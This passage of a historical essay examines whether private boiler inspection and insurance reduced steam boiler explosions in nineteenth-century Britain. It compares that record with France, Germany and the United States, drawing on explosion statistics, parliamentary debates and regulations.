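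Inspectors also made mistakes. In the same debate the ironmaster Lowthian Bell, who had worked with steam engines for about forty years, said he had known boilers to explode immediately after an inspector pronounced them safe. Grace's Guide's *Engine, Boiler and Employers' Liability Insurance Co* records that in 1901 a Board of Trade report found that the insurer's inspector had contributed through neglect to an explosion at an electricity works in Sydenham. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 had given the Board power to investigate such cases, so the public no longer had to rely on an insurer's account of its own work.

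Most owners had no inspector in 1870. Hiller estimated that private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, while witnesses put the national total at 100,000 to 200,000. According to the bookseller's description of Longridge's reports, Longridge's company alone insured nearly 20,000 by the early 1870s, so Hiller, who worked for a competitor, may have guessed too low. Fressoz estimates that about half of British boilers were insured by the 1880s.

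### Who paid for deaths and injuries

The early policies mainly protected property. The association's guarantee did not cover deaths or injuries, and for much of the century the British authorities considered insurance against liability to the public contrary to public policy. Injured workers also rarely won damages from their employers. An explosion that killed ten people might therefore cost the insurer no more than one that only wrecked the boiler house.

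British insurers wanted the law to hold owners responsible for boiler explosions. Fressoz says they told legislators about the injustices injured workers suffered, because owners who feared having to pay for an explosion were more likely to buy a policy. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 made it easier for workers to claim compensation, and that year the Engine and Boiler Insurance Company added "Employers' Liability" to its name.

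A similar change took place in the United States. By 1916 a single policy could cover the owner's liability for deaths and injuries as well as damage to property. Fitch links the growth in cover partly to new state laws on liability and workers' compensation. Until a few years earlier, insurers had considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler a proper average. In 1905 an explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed property worth about $250,000. A $5,000 policy would have covered 2 percent of the property loss. As the law made owners pay more for accidents, insurers took on larger risks and had more to gain from careful inspection.

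Both the association and the insurers nevertheless opposed bills for compulsory government inspection. Marten, whose company sold inspections, argued that even a perfect government system would take responsibility away from owners. Fairbairn had earlier made a similar objection to insurance, and it could equally have applied to private inspection. In 1870 Fairbairn told the parliamentary committee that if an owner had submitted to inspection, neither the owner nor the inspecting body could be blamed for an explosion.

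Burt said he could hardly regard the argument about responsibility as honest when manufacturers made it. Another MP, Joseph Cowen, said people had made the same prediction about mines, factories and ships, but owners there had taken no less care after government inspection began. Alexander Macdonald, who also supported Burt's motion, questioned how much responsibility owners already had. He said an owner might lose his boiler and the brickwork around it, but the widows and orphans went to the workhouse without compensation.

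## Insured and uninsured boilers compared

Britain offers the best test of private inspection because, until the start of the twentieth century, factory owners who paid for inspection were under the same law as those who did not. But owners chose whether to pay, so a selection effect may explain part of any difference between the two groups.

### Explosions and deaths from 1800

Bartrip gives these figures for Britain:

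| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 5.2 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 7.7 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 20.9 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 48.6 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 71.0 |
| 1878–85 (eight years) | 326 | 329 | 41.1 |

The counts before 1850 are almost certainly too low. Boiler explosions were a serious problem by the standards of the 1860s. Between 1863 and 1868 they killed 390 people, while accidents on the whole British railway network killed 244 passengers.

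The table omits 1870 to 1877 because the figures for those years are doubtful. The explosion and death counts are identical in each year from 1871 to 1875. If the explosion counts are the correct ones, there were 55 to 68 explosions a year from 1870 to 1874, more than the 1860s average, and the decline began only in 1875. From 1881 to 1885 there were on average 38 explosions and 33 deaths a year.

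As on the rivers, a few disasters could account for most of a year's deaths. Hansard records that in February 1882 the MP Hugh Mason told the Commons about recent explosions at Batley, Walsall and Glasgow that had killed a total of 66 people. Bartrip's total for 1880 is 71 deaths. If all three disasters happened that year, the other 33 explosions killed five people.

### Seven explosions or two

In the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, according to Fressoz, but only about 2 in 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. The figure of 6 includes the insured boilers, so the uninsured ones must have been more dangerous than that. If *c* is coverage, the share of boilers under inspection, then

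overall rate = *c* × insured rate + (1 − *c*) × uninsured rate

With 20 percent coverage, this becomes 6 = 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × *u*, so the uninsured rate *u* is 7. An uninsured boiler was three and a half times as likely to explode as an insured one.

By the 1880s insurers covered about half of British boilers. If the rates for insured and uninsured boilers had stayed at 2 and 7, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7, or 4.5. Fressoz gives an actual rate of 4.9 for 1882 to 1892, which is close and seems to support his view that insurers brought the British rate down. But the comparison assumes that inspection caused the whole gap between 7 and 2. It also depends on knowing how many boilers there were and what counted as an explosion.

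Nobody had counted the boilers. Fressoz uses insurers' estimates of about 90,000 in the 1860s and 120,000 in the late 1880s. Witnesses before Parliament in 1870 gave estimates from 100,000 to 200,000, and in 1882 Mason offered a "rough guess" of 100,000. In 1902 Parliament still asked only for an "estimated number" in an order for boiler statistics printed in Hansard.

At 6 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year, 90,000 boilers would have 54 explosions, close to the average of about 55 a year in the four years to 1870, when Marten recorded 219. In the next table, only the total number of boilers changes. The number of explosions stays at 54, and insurers are assumed to have covered 18,000 boilers, with 2 explosions per 10,000.

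| Boilers in Britain | Overall rate per 10,000 | Uninsured rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 100,000 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| 200,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If there were 200,000 boilers nationally, most of the gap between the insured and uninsured rates disappears. The insured rate of 2 is more reliable than the uninsured rate of 7 because insurers knew how many boilers they covered, while the uninsured rate depends on an estimate of the national total. A low estimate made uninsured boilers look more dangerous, which benefited the companies that supplied it, though there is no sign that they chose it for that reason.

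The definition of an explosion also changed. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* defines a boiler as almost any closed vessel that makes steam, heats liquid or takes in steam for heating. Officials therefore investigated many failures that earlier observers would probably have ignored. For example, the Board of Trade's *Explosion from a Cast Iron Evaporator* describes how a ship's apparatus for topping up the boilers' feed water burst off Montevideo and scalded two engineers. In the first 32 years under the act, the Board dealt with an average of 72.8 explosions and 26.3 deaths a year. That is about one death for every three explosions, compared with about three deaths for every two explosions in the 1860s. Boilers may have become less deadly, but the Board was also counting smaller accidents.

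This makes the rate of 4.9 hard to compare with the rate of 6 for the 1860s. A rate of 4.9 would mean 49 to 59 explosions a year among 100,000 to 120,000 boilers, but Bartrip's figures for 1881 to 1885 average only 38, which gives a rate of 3.2 to 3.8. The growth of insurance could explain a fall only to 4.5, so something else must also have made boilers safer, even if inspection caused the whole gap between insured and uninsured boilers.

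### Careful owners and rejected boilers

A witness told Parliament in 1870 that the firms that paid for inspection were safety-conscious and kept their boilers in good order anyway. Mason said that the Manchester association included the largest steam users in the country. Large firms could more easily afford skilled attendants and new boilers. Another MP in the 1882 debate, Ecroyd, said that accidents happened chiefly with small boilers. If large firms bought most of the policies, this would have made insured boilers look safer.

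The owner of the Batley boiler was at the other extreme. He had bought it second-hand, used it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve to raise the pressure. An owner like that was unlikely to ask for an inspection.

Insurers also widened the gap by refusing boilers they thought dangerous. If the owner repaired or scrapped the boiler, the refusal may have prevented an explosion. But if he kept using it and it burst, the explosion counted against the uninsured group, so the refusal improved the insurer's record without making the boiler any safer.

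It is possible to work out how much these differences would matter. Suppose that inspection caused only half of the gap of 5 explosions per 10,000 boilers, and that the rest came from the insured owners' own care. An ordinary owner who took out a policy would then reduce his rate from 7 to 4.5, rather than to 2. Once coverage reached half, the original 20 percent of boilers would still have a rate of 2, the newly insured 30 percent would have a rate of 4.5, and the uninsured half would stay at 7:

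0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.25

If inspection had no effect, the overall rate would stay at 6 however many owners bought insurance, because careful owners would only have moved from the uninsured group to the insured one. A selection effect can therefore explain why insured boilers were safer, but not why British boilers as a whole became safer. That makes the national decline better evidence for inspection than the gap between insured and uninsured boilers, as long as other causes do not account for it.

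Mason, who had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association, repeated its claim to a record without deaths, though he spoke only of members' employees. At the average explosion rate for the 1860s, roughly 2,000 boilers would have had about 32 explosions over 27 years, killing nearly 50 people. If Mason was right, luck cannot explain the difference. But his claim does not show whether the association's inspectors or its members deserve the credit.

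Comparing regions could help separate the effect of inspection from selection. Boiler insurance reached different parts of the country at different times: companies named after the Midlands, Yorkshire and Scotland were founded in 1862, 1873 and 1882 respectively. If explosions in each region fell soon after local owners began buying insurance, and did not fall elsewhere at the same time, selection would be a poor explanation. This comparison would require knowing where each company sold policies, because some sold them well outside their home district.

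From 1882 an owner whose boiler exploded had to tell the Board of Trade which company or association had last inspected or insured it. In *Report to Board of Trade*, Moggridge used such information to classify the 68 explosions in the year to June 1914. Inspecting bodies had been responsible for 29 of the boilers or other vessels, and 13 had gone without a competent inspection for several years.

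These numbers do not show that inspection failed, because Moggridge did not say how many boilers of each kind had not exploded. If inspected boilers made up well over half of the total, 29 explosions out of 68 would be a good result. Fourteen of the 29 explosions had a cause other than a defect in the boiler's material. One, for instance, followed an attendant's failure to test the water gauge properly. The figures also include explosions on ships, and by 1914 Britain had begun to regulate factory boilers, so the figures are weak evidence about voluntary inspection on land.

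### Insurers, steel and the law

Fressoz concludes that the insurers' inspections reduced explosions in Britain, while Bartrip writes that private inspection "was never effective in controlling explosions". The two disagree less than this suggests, because Bartrip accepts that the inspecting bodies had good safety records. He objects that owners did not have to use them and that fewer than a fifth of boilers were under inspection in 1870.

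The figures for the 1860s are consistent with both views. If inspection caused the whole gap between insured and uninsured boilers, covering a fifth of boilers reduced the national rate from 7 to 6, preventing one explosion in seven. Covering half would have prevented more than a third, and uninsured boilers would still have caused more than three quarters of the remaining explosions. Inspection could therefore have worked well for people near insured boilers even though most explosions nationally still happened.

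The two historians differ more over why explosions declined after about 1870. Bartrip finds the decline difficult to explain and lists several possible causes besides inspection. Mild steel, which is stronger in tension than wrought iron, began to replace it in 1865. In the 1850s makers began to brace the flat ends of boilers with triangular plates, and from about 1866 they attached the ends by bending the edge of the end plate instead of using a separate strip of angle iron. According to Marten, the flexing of the ends damaged that strip. In the 1870s, drilled rivet holes and machine riveting became normal.

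Better boilers could account for the whole fall in the explosion rate from 6 to 4.9, without any help from insurers. Suppose owners had replaced half of the 90,000 boilers of the 1860s by the late 1880s. The total had grown to 120,000 by then, so 75,000 would have been new. If the 45,000 old boilers kept exploding at a rate of 6, the new ones would need a rate of 4.2, only 30 percent lower, to bring the average down to 4.9.

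Owners may not have replaced their boilers this quickly. Marten knew of plain cylindrical boilers that had been working for fifty or sixty years. Insurers may also have sped up the change, since they charged more for old boilers and refused to insure the worst. In that case, insurers deserve some of the credit for the benefit of steel and machine riveting, and adding up separate effects for insurance and engineering would count that share twice.

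Trade conditions may have contributed too. Fressoz notes that explosions rose and fell with the economic cycle, because owners pushed their boilers hard and delayed maintenance when business was good. British trade was poor in the late 1870s, when explosions were falling. The slump could have made the initial drop larger, but it can't explain why explosions stayed low for years afterwards.

Two new laws came too late to start the decline. The first was the Employers' Liability Act of 1880. Before then, under a rule called common employment, injured workers usually lost their claims if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. The act gave owners a stronger reason to maintain their boilers, but explosions had already fallen to 36 in 1880, and there were 36 again in 1881.

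The second was the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, which required a boiler's owner or user to report an explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours or face a fine of up to £20. The Board could then send an engineer to investigate, or set up a court that included an engineer and a lawyer. The court could enter buildings, summon witnesses, demand documents and order anyone it summoned to pay for the inquiry. The Board had to publish the findings.

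The Batley case had shown the need for expert inquiries. The coroner's jury decided the explosion was an accident, despite the stone on the safety valve. After complaints from MPs, the Home Secretary ordered a scientific investigation. The owner was then convicted of manslaughter and, according to Mason, spent a year in prison. Trade unionists hoped that official inquiries would also help injured workers prove negligence under the 1880 act.

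The new law provided for inquiries after boiler explosions but did not require inspections to prevent them. Joseph Chamberlain, the president of the Board of Trade, argued that inquiries into railway accidents and shipwrecks had done much good, and that knowing the cause of an accident was halfway to preventing it. Another MP, Mac Iver, replied that inquiries already took place and that the country needed a proper system of inspection. The number of explosions stayed about the same over the next few years. Bartrip counts 39 in 1882, 42 in 1883, 37 in 1884 and 38 in 1885.

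The inquiries may have had more effect later, as engineers read the reports and owners learned that neglect could be expensive. In the year to June 1914 the Board held four formal investigations, and in three the courts blamed people connected with the boiler and ordered payments totalling £780. In 1890 Parliament extended the system to ships and mines. Bartrip says the extension also covered domestic boilers and those in government service, but the text of the *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* in the Irish Statute Book keeps both exemptions.

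Of these causes, insurance and better construction fit the timing best, because both were spreading before explosions began to fall. The national figures don't show how much each contributed. Comparing insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and design would better isolate the effect of insurance, since both groups would be built the same way.

### How private inspectors opposed compulsory inspection

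If inspection worked, the obvious way to raise coverage was to make it compulsory. In 1866, after a boiler explosion brought down a textile mill, the engineer Robert Rawlinson proposed to the Home Office that private bodies inspect boilers and that factory inspectors, who were government officials, check the certificates. The Home Office called his ideas "practical and valuable" but did not act on them.

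Fairbairn had already proposed a different arrangement to the government in 1864, under which the government would investigate every explosion and his association would inspect boilers in return for an annual grant and a fee for each visit. The association expected some form of government intervention, and the offer would have given it official work without creating a new department of government inspectors. The Home Office showed some interest but let the matter drop.

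Three MPs introduced a bill in April 1869 to have the Board of Trade register, inspect and test boilers throughout the country. The association sent the Home Secretary a memorial against it, met him a week after the bill's first reading, and recommended that coroners use expert engineers instead. Hiller of the National company wrote to the Board of Trade that government inspection would be costly, inconvenience owners and hold back improvements in boilers. He suggested that the government recommend companies like his. In July, board members of another insurer went to London to lobby MPs. The sponsors withdrew the bill in August without a debate, and Bartrip thinks pressure from the private inspectors was probably the reason.

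A similar bill in 1870 led to a select committee of MPs. Its chairman, John Hick, also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. Nine of the MPs represented seats in Lancashire, where the association and several insurers were based, and at least eleven came from manufacturing or merchant families. No trade union officials gave evidence.

Four of the five proposals the committee heard would have made inspection compulsory in some form, and in 1871 it rejected all four. It thought that explosions which inspection could prevent were too rare to justify compulsion, and that owners would take less care if inspection were compulsory. It recommended that owners have to prove that an explosion was beyond their control, that Parliament abolish the rule of common employment, and that officials investigate every explosion. These changes would have made negligent owners much easier to sue and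 helped insurers sell policies. Bills to enact the main recommendations failed in 1871 and 1872.

Mason, who sponsored the 1882 act, was the association's president. He hoped to persuade owners to join a voluntary association, and he told the Commons that the aim was "not to enforce inspection". During the rest of the decade, union-backed bills to require inspection, insurance or qualified attendants all failed, largely because the private inspecting bodies opposed them.

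There were other obstacles besides these bodies. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each wanted the other to take responsibility for boilers. Unions cared more about having competent attendants, and said that inspection alone would not satisfy the working classes. Politicians also disagreed about what caused explosions. According to Hansard, the Earl of Derby told the Lords that bad boilers caused nearly all of them, while Captain Aylmer blamed untrained men and proposed that anyone in charge of a boiler should hold a government certificate, which the Commons rejected.

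The delay may have led to many deaths. If compulsory inspection had brought all 90,000 boilers of the 1860s down to the insured rate of 2, there would have been 36 fewer explosions a year. At about 1.5 deaths each, that would have saved more than 50 people a year. This is close to the most that inspection could have achieved on these figures, because inspection would have to account for the whole gap in explosion rates, and reluctant owners would have to make repairs as readily as willing ones. Even a quarter of that benefit would have saved more than a hundred lives in a decade. Any estimate of what private inspectors achieved should therefore subtract the harm they did by delaying a law, if the law would have worked.

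### Hartford's records and the Rochester explosion

American records do not provide an equivalent comparison, although HSB collected much of the data needed for one. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that HSB counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other group.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company's *The Locomotive* for January 1890 reports that the company's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers in November 1889 and examined 3,552 of them inside and out. They found 681 dangerous defects and judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use. The same issue describes 18 explosions, including one left over from October. Among the boilers that exploded were those of a threshing engine, a brewery, three sawmills and a new locomotive on its first trip. The entries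 give the place and the victims, but not whether the boiler was insured or had been inspected.

At that pace, inspectors would have condemned more than 400 boilers in a year, while the magazine had listed only 161 explosions nationwide by the end of November. Like HSB's count of dangerous defects, the number condemned is a poor estimate of explosions prevented. If HSB's policy records survive, a historian could match them with the explosions listed in the magazine and calculate separate explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers. Sawmills would need a separate comparison, because an insured city factory and an uninsured sawmill in a forest differed in much more than inspection.

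On 22 November 1897 an insured boiler exploded at the Graves Elevator Works in Rochester, New York, killing the fireman and Patrick Shields, an HSB inspector. Shields had come to check the gauges and valves and had been in the boiler room for no more than five minutes. According to American Machinist, the boiler was at its usual pressure of 90 pounds per square inch, and there was no evidence of carelessness. The boiler was only four years old, and tests of its steel plates had given good results.

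HSB's president, J. M. Allen, blamed a crack in a lengthwise seam. The plates overlapped there, so the inner plate hid the crack from anyone inside the boiler. The crack had not yet come through to the outside, and brickwork also covered that part of the shell. Allen did not think any inspection could have found the crack without cutting up the boiler. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but before the explosion the company had published a description of a similar hidden crack that it had found in a boiler that was still in service and seemed to be in good condition.

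The explosion proves that a fairly new, well-kept boiler could pass inspection and still burst. It is also hard to blame on an inspector's indifference, since Shields was in the room. But one explosion is almost no evidence of how often inspection failed. Even at the British insured rate of 2 per 10,000, a company with as many boilers as HSB visited in November 1889 would expect about two explosions a year. The case also does not show that inspectors usually missed cracks near seams. By the late 1880s, according to *Steam*, HSB's inspectors had found 24,944 fractures in or near seams or along lines of rivets, 11,259 of them already dangerous.

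It was up to the boilermaker to prevent this kind of crack. HSB thought the damage began when workers hammered the edge of a cold plate into shape after rolling it. It advised makers to bend both ends of the plate to the right curve before rolling it, and to use steel that could bend double without cracking. Allen said his company had protested against the hammering when it saw it and had sent printed warnings to boilermakers across the country. He could not say whether the maker of the Rochester boiler had hammered its plates this way, and his company had no power to forbid the practice.

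## Explosion rates in four countries

By the 1880s, Britain left the inspection of factory boilers to private bodies, while France and much of Germany required it by law. The United States had a specialist insurer, HSB, but no national law for boilers on land. Fressoz compares the four countries for 1882 to 1892. The last column below shows deaths per explosion, calculated from his figures.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per explosion |
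|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.45 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.98 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |

On these figures, an American boiler was about four times as likely to explode as a British or French one and nine times as likely as a German one. The American death rate was about 21 times the German rate.

The explosion rates in Britain and France differ by only 2 percent. France had about 60,000 boilers in the 1880s, so its rate works out to about 29 explosions a year, or 320 over the whole period. Chance could easily change a total of that size by 5 percent, more than the difference between the two countries.

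### Where the figures come from

Fressoz cites four sources for the table: French mining statistics published in 1899, a 1907 edition of Thurston's boiler manual, a 1910 article by Frederick Crum in an insurance weekly, and Hunter's 1986 history of American steam power. He does not say which source covers which country or define an explosion. He also writes that the United States had as many explosions in a month as Germany had in a year, with about the same number of boilers. That would make the American rate twelve times the German one instead of nine, so he may have combined figures from different years.

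The French boiler count is probably the best of the four, because the state's mining engineers kept detailed statistics. The British count is an insurers' estimate. At least some later German records were also thorough. *Die Dampfkesselüberwachung in Baden im Jahrzehnt 1900/1909*, a report on one German state, used the registers of the authorities and inspection societies. It counted 4,687 boilers in 1909, including 1,517 portable engines and 193 boilers on steamships and dredgers. If officials also included such boilers in the national count in the 1880s, the German rate covers much more than factories.

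Nobody seems to have had a comparable register of American boilers. HSB recorded 170 explosions in 1880, and *Steam* gives 198 for 1887 and says that the average over ten years was about the same. A rate of 20 per 10,000 would therefore require between 85,000 and 99,000 boilers in the country. According to Scientific American, HSB's total for 1880 included 18 explosions on locomotives and fire engines and 15 on steamboats and other floating equipment. If the estimate of boilers left out boilers of these kinds, the rate is too high, and without those 33 explosions it would be about 16 per 10,000.

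On the other hand, HSB probably missed some explosions. *Steam* says that many went unrecorded, although its publisher made boilers advertised as safer and so had a reason to stress the danger. The high number of deaths per explosion also suggests that small accidents are missing from the American figures. Britain's Board of Trade did count smaller accidents.

The British row seems to reflect the Board's broad definition of an explosion. With 120,000 boilers, it implies about 29 deaths a year, close to the Board's long-run average of 26. Bartrip's lower count of explosions for 1881 to 1885 would put the British rate between 3.2 and 3.8, clearly below the French rate. The order of Britain and France, the two middle countries, therefore depends on what counts as an explosion.

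The American result is harder to attribute to a miscount of boilers. For the recorded explosions to give a rate as low as 4.9, the United States would have needed 350,000 to 400,000 boilers, about four times the number the table implies.

### The French thickness rule

France regulated boilers before it had many of them. At the start of the 1820s it had about 200 steam engines, while Britain had thousands. A strict British rule would have condemned equipment that owners had already paid for.

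*L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) traces the French rules to a dispute over steam engines in cities. In March 1822, after newspapers reported explosions in Britain and America, the interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of houses. The Paris health council refused to apply the ban. It pointed out that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by overloading the safety valve, and that high-pressure engines burned far less coal. The council was willing to accept an owner's promise to keep the pressure down, but the prefect of police wanted safety built into the boiler itself.

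The minister withdrew the ban and asked the Academy of Sciences for advice. A committee that included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the physicist André-Marie Ampère proposed safety devices that a worker could not easily defeat. A royal ordinance of 29 October 1823 made them compulsory. A boiler for use above two atmospheres needed two safety valves, two fusible plates, a hydrostatic test and an official stamp before it could be sold, as the Annales des Mines' *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823* explained to officials. One of the valves had to be out of the attendant's reach. State mining engineers supervised the tests and were supposed to inspect each boiler once a year.

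The rules also tried to limit the damage from an explosion. According to an extract in the Annales des Mines, they barred dwellings and workshops above the boiler room and required a wall at least a metre thick between the boiler and the neighbours. The windows had to be light and open outwards, presumably so that a blast would escape through them.

In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the plate. Fressoz believes it was the first equation to define the legal form of a technical object:

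*t* = 0.018 × *d* × (*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness, *d* is the diameter and *n* is the highest working pressure in atmospheres. Subtracting 1 allows for the air pressing on the outside. Fressoz does not give the units of length, but the formula makes sense only if the diameter is in centimetres and the thickness is in millimetres.

For comparison, take the standard boiler in the American steamboat act of 1852, which was 42 inches (107 centimetres) across and worked at 110 pounds per square inch, or about 7.5 atmospheres above the outside air. The French formula gives

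*t* = 0.018 × 107 × 7.5 + 3 = 17.4 millimetres

The American boiler's plate was a quarter of an inch (6.35 millimetres) thick, so the French boiler's would have been nearly three times as thick. If the diameter were also in millimetres, the formula would require plate almost 15 centimetres thick, which no boilermaker could have used.

The safety margin confirms the choice of units. Mining engineers tested a boiler at five times its working pressure, and the government wanted the plate to withstand twice the test pressure, so the plate was meant to withstand ten times the working pressure. Without the extra 3 millimetres, the formula gives a stress of about 4,100 pounds per square inch at working pressure. Ten times that is 41,000, a reasonable strength for wrought iron.

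The margin was so large partly because iron varied in quality and the mining administration did not trust merchants' grading of it. The administration also wanted boilers to remain strong enough to pass the test after long use. French boilermakers complained about the waste of metal, and British engineers thought the quality of the iron mattered more than its thickness.

The rule may have had an unintended benefit. The required thickness rose with the diameter, so the rule favoured boilers that heat water in narrow tubes. At the same pressure, a tube 10 centimetres across needed only 4.4 millimetres of metal. Fressoz thinks the rule helped to encourage the water-tube boiler that the engineer Julien Belleville developed after 1850 and advertised as explosion-proof.

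### What a thick plate cannot prevent

Extra metal delays a failure from corrosion but does not stop the corrosion. Suppose corrosion removes a millimetre of plate a year, evenly, from each boiler in the example, and both are made of iron that breaks at 46,200 pounds per square inch. Either boiler would burst in ordinary use once its plate thinned to about 1.3 millimetres, which would take about five years for the American boiler and about sixteen for the French one. Someone would still have to notice the thinning in time to repair or scrap the boiler.

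French mining engineers were badly placed to notice corrosion because they visited only once a year and looked only at the outside of the boiler. They mainly checked that it had its fusible plates, water gauge and other required fittings. British insurers' engineers also went inside and recorded how corrosion was progressing. According to a manual published by a Paris engineering school in 1830, obeying the French standards protected owners in court even though most accidents came from poor maintenance.

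Many owners did not obey the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, in Alsace, reported that only four of the twenty boilers in his department had fusible plates. Breaches were so common that judges did not consider one enough to convict. The industrial society of Mulhouse, in the same department, also objected on safety grounds that the attendant could not check whether the second valve had stuck if it was locked away.

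Explosions remained fairly common under these rules. French officials recorded 58 between 1827 and 1848, or about 2.6 a year. France had roughly 3,000 industrial steam engines in 1838, which suggests a rate of about 9 explosions per 10,000 engines a year. The estimate is crude because the number of engines was growing quickly and some of the explosions may have been on ships, but it doesn't suggest that the thickness rule made French boilers exceptionally safe.

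Fressoz suspects that mining engineers blamed workers to hide their own failures. The engineers attributed a third of the 58 explosions to attendants, while he reports that British inspecting bodies in the 1850s attributed only a tenth to them. But in 1870 Marten, who also worked for a British insurer, attributed 54 of 219 explosions to attendants, about a quarter, which is much closer to the engineers' share.

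The table does not test the thickness rule, because France had already abolished it in a decree of January 1865, which also ended the yearly visits by mining engineers. According to the Ministère des travaux publics' *Circulaire du 03/12/26 relative à l'application du décret du 2 avril 1926* (1926), the decrees in force from 1865 until 1926 let builders choose their own materials and methods as long as the boiler passed its hydrostatic tests. Some older boilers were still in use in the 1880s, but the total had grown from about 25,000 in the 1860s to 60,000, so most must have been built after the rule ended.

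Manufacturers in Mulhouse founded an inspection association in 1865 on the model of the Manchester Steam Users' Association, and owners elsewhere in France set up eleven more between 1870 and 1900. In 1880 the government made a yearly internal and external inspection compulsory but did not specify who should carry it out. At the start of the twentieth century the associations inspected only about 30 percent of the country's 100,000 boilers. The French rate of 4.8 is therefore the rate for a country where inspection was compulsory, but the state did little of it directly and private associations reached a minority of boilers.

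### German inspection associations

Prussia, the largest German state, also began with rules about equipment. Poerschke (1911), in *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland*, dates them to a royal order of 1831 on installing and using steam engines. Further rules over the next two decades covered the approval of new boilers and precautions in running them. He writes that these rules proved inadequate in practice, because a boiler that was safe when new would stay safe only if someone kept checking it.

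A law of 7 May 1856 therefore required regular inspections. Owners had to admit the inspectors, who were the government's district building officials, and pay their fees. But the law required only external inspections, in which the official checked the safety devices while the boiler was running. Poerschke thought this gave only a modest degree of safety. In some places owners formed associations to add internal inspections, for which someone climbed inside the cold, empty boiler.

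Baden, in the south-west, had no boiler inspections when a brewery boiler exploded in Mannheim in 1865, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. The website Meile der Innovationen attributes the explosion to a crack that an inspector could have found. In January 1866, 22 businessmen founded an inspection association with government support. The state later made inspection compulsory. Schlusser's collection of regulations, *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossherzogthum Baden*, reprints a law that required owners to admit official experts, supply the workers and equipment the experts needed, and pay for the inspection. Breaching the duties in the law's first article could bring a fine of 600 marks or three months in prison. An order of March 1874 put the law into effect.

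Boiler owners in Hamburg founded an association in 1869. By 1873 the associations had an umbrella organisation, which issued standards for construction and maintenance, according to the German broadcaster DW. In 1877, according to TÜV Rheinland, 80 boiler operators formed an association for the Rhineland. These associations were forerunners of today's TÜV bodies, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial plant. Michael Adams, a professor at Hamburg University who studied them, told DW that "state safety supervision was privatized" at the technical level.

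The government kept some oversight. In the small northern duchy of Oldenburg, the *Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums, betreffend die Genehmigung und Untersuchung von Dampfkesseln* (Gesetzblatt für das Herzogtum Oldenburg, 1910) let associations supervise boilers but reserved some approval tests for state inspectors, who also had to ensure that every boiler was regularly supervised. A careless owner who left his association would therefore have come back under the state's inspector, whereas in Britain an owner whom every insurer had refused could keep operating without any inspector.

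By about 1900, 28 German associations with 273 engineers were monitoring 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV Nord's *From DÜV to TÜV*. That averages 326 boilers per engineer, so visiting each boiler once a year would have meant inspecting about one every working day. TÜV Nord does not give Germany's total number of boilers, so the share the associations covered is uncertain. In states such as Prussia and Baden, though, boiler owners had to accept inspection whether or not they joined an association.

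TÜV Nord also says that accidents fell rapidly once the associations began work, and describes them as a voluntary commitment by owners. It gives no accident figures from before the associations existed, and it is descended from them, so this account is convenient for it. Prussian owners already had to accept inspection by officials, but they could choose a more thorough inspection by their own engineers.

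### Why American boilers exploded so often

Fressoz writes that HSB failed to attract customers and reduce risk as insurers had in Britain. HSB's own records suggest that its coverage was not negligible, though low coverage is a natural explanation for the high American rate. Its inspectors examined 3,552 boilers inside and out in November 1889. If that month was typical, HSB was inspecting about 43,000 boilers if each had one such examination a year, or about 21,000 if each had two. Coverage would then have been 22 to 43 percent of 99,000 boilers, compared with about half in Britain.

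Low coverage could explain only a small part of the difference, even if HSB had insured nobody. Uninsured British boilers had an estimated explosion rate of about 7 per 10,000 in the 1860s, so a country with similar boilers and no inspection would have had a rate near 7. The American rate was 20. Unless that figure is badly wrong, something besides the lack of inspection must have made American boilers more dangerous.

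Fressoz points to sawmills, which were scattered through the forests and often ran on poor machinery with little supervision. Fitch, writing from an insurer's point of view, said that sawmill and woodworking boilers exploded considerably more often than those of street railways and power companies, at least partly because they received worse care. Private inspection also cost more at small, isolated plants, including some of those that needed it most.

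But sawmills do not explain the whole gap either. Sawing, planing and woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880. Excluding these, along with the locomotives, fire engines and vessels, leaves 90 explosions. Even if the total of 85,000 boilers still includes those in sawmills, the rate is about 10.6 per 10,000 boilers, more than twice the British or French figure. Removing the sawmill boilers from the total would raise the rate further.

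Germany and France also had many small engines away from factories. Fressoz says portable engines for threshing grain were more dangerous than other French boilers, and about a third of the boilers in Baden in 1909 were portable. The mix of users therefore probably made less difference than how boilers were built and maintained.

Cheap construction may have been a more general problem, since the United States had no national standard for factory boilers. That would fit a high explosion rate even outside the sawmills, but nobody has compared the plate, seams or age of ordinary boilers in the four countries. The United States did have some boiler laws on land. *Boiler Explosions*, an article calling for compulsory inspection, assumed that most states had some kind of supervision but called it so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing". It also complained that many attendants on land were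 completely unfit for the work.

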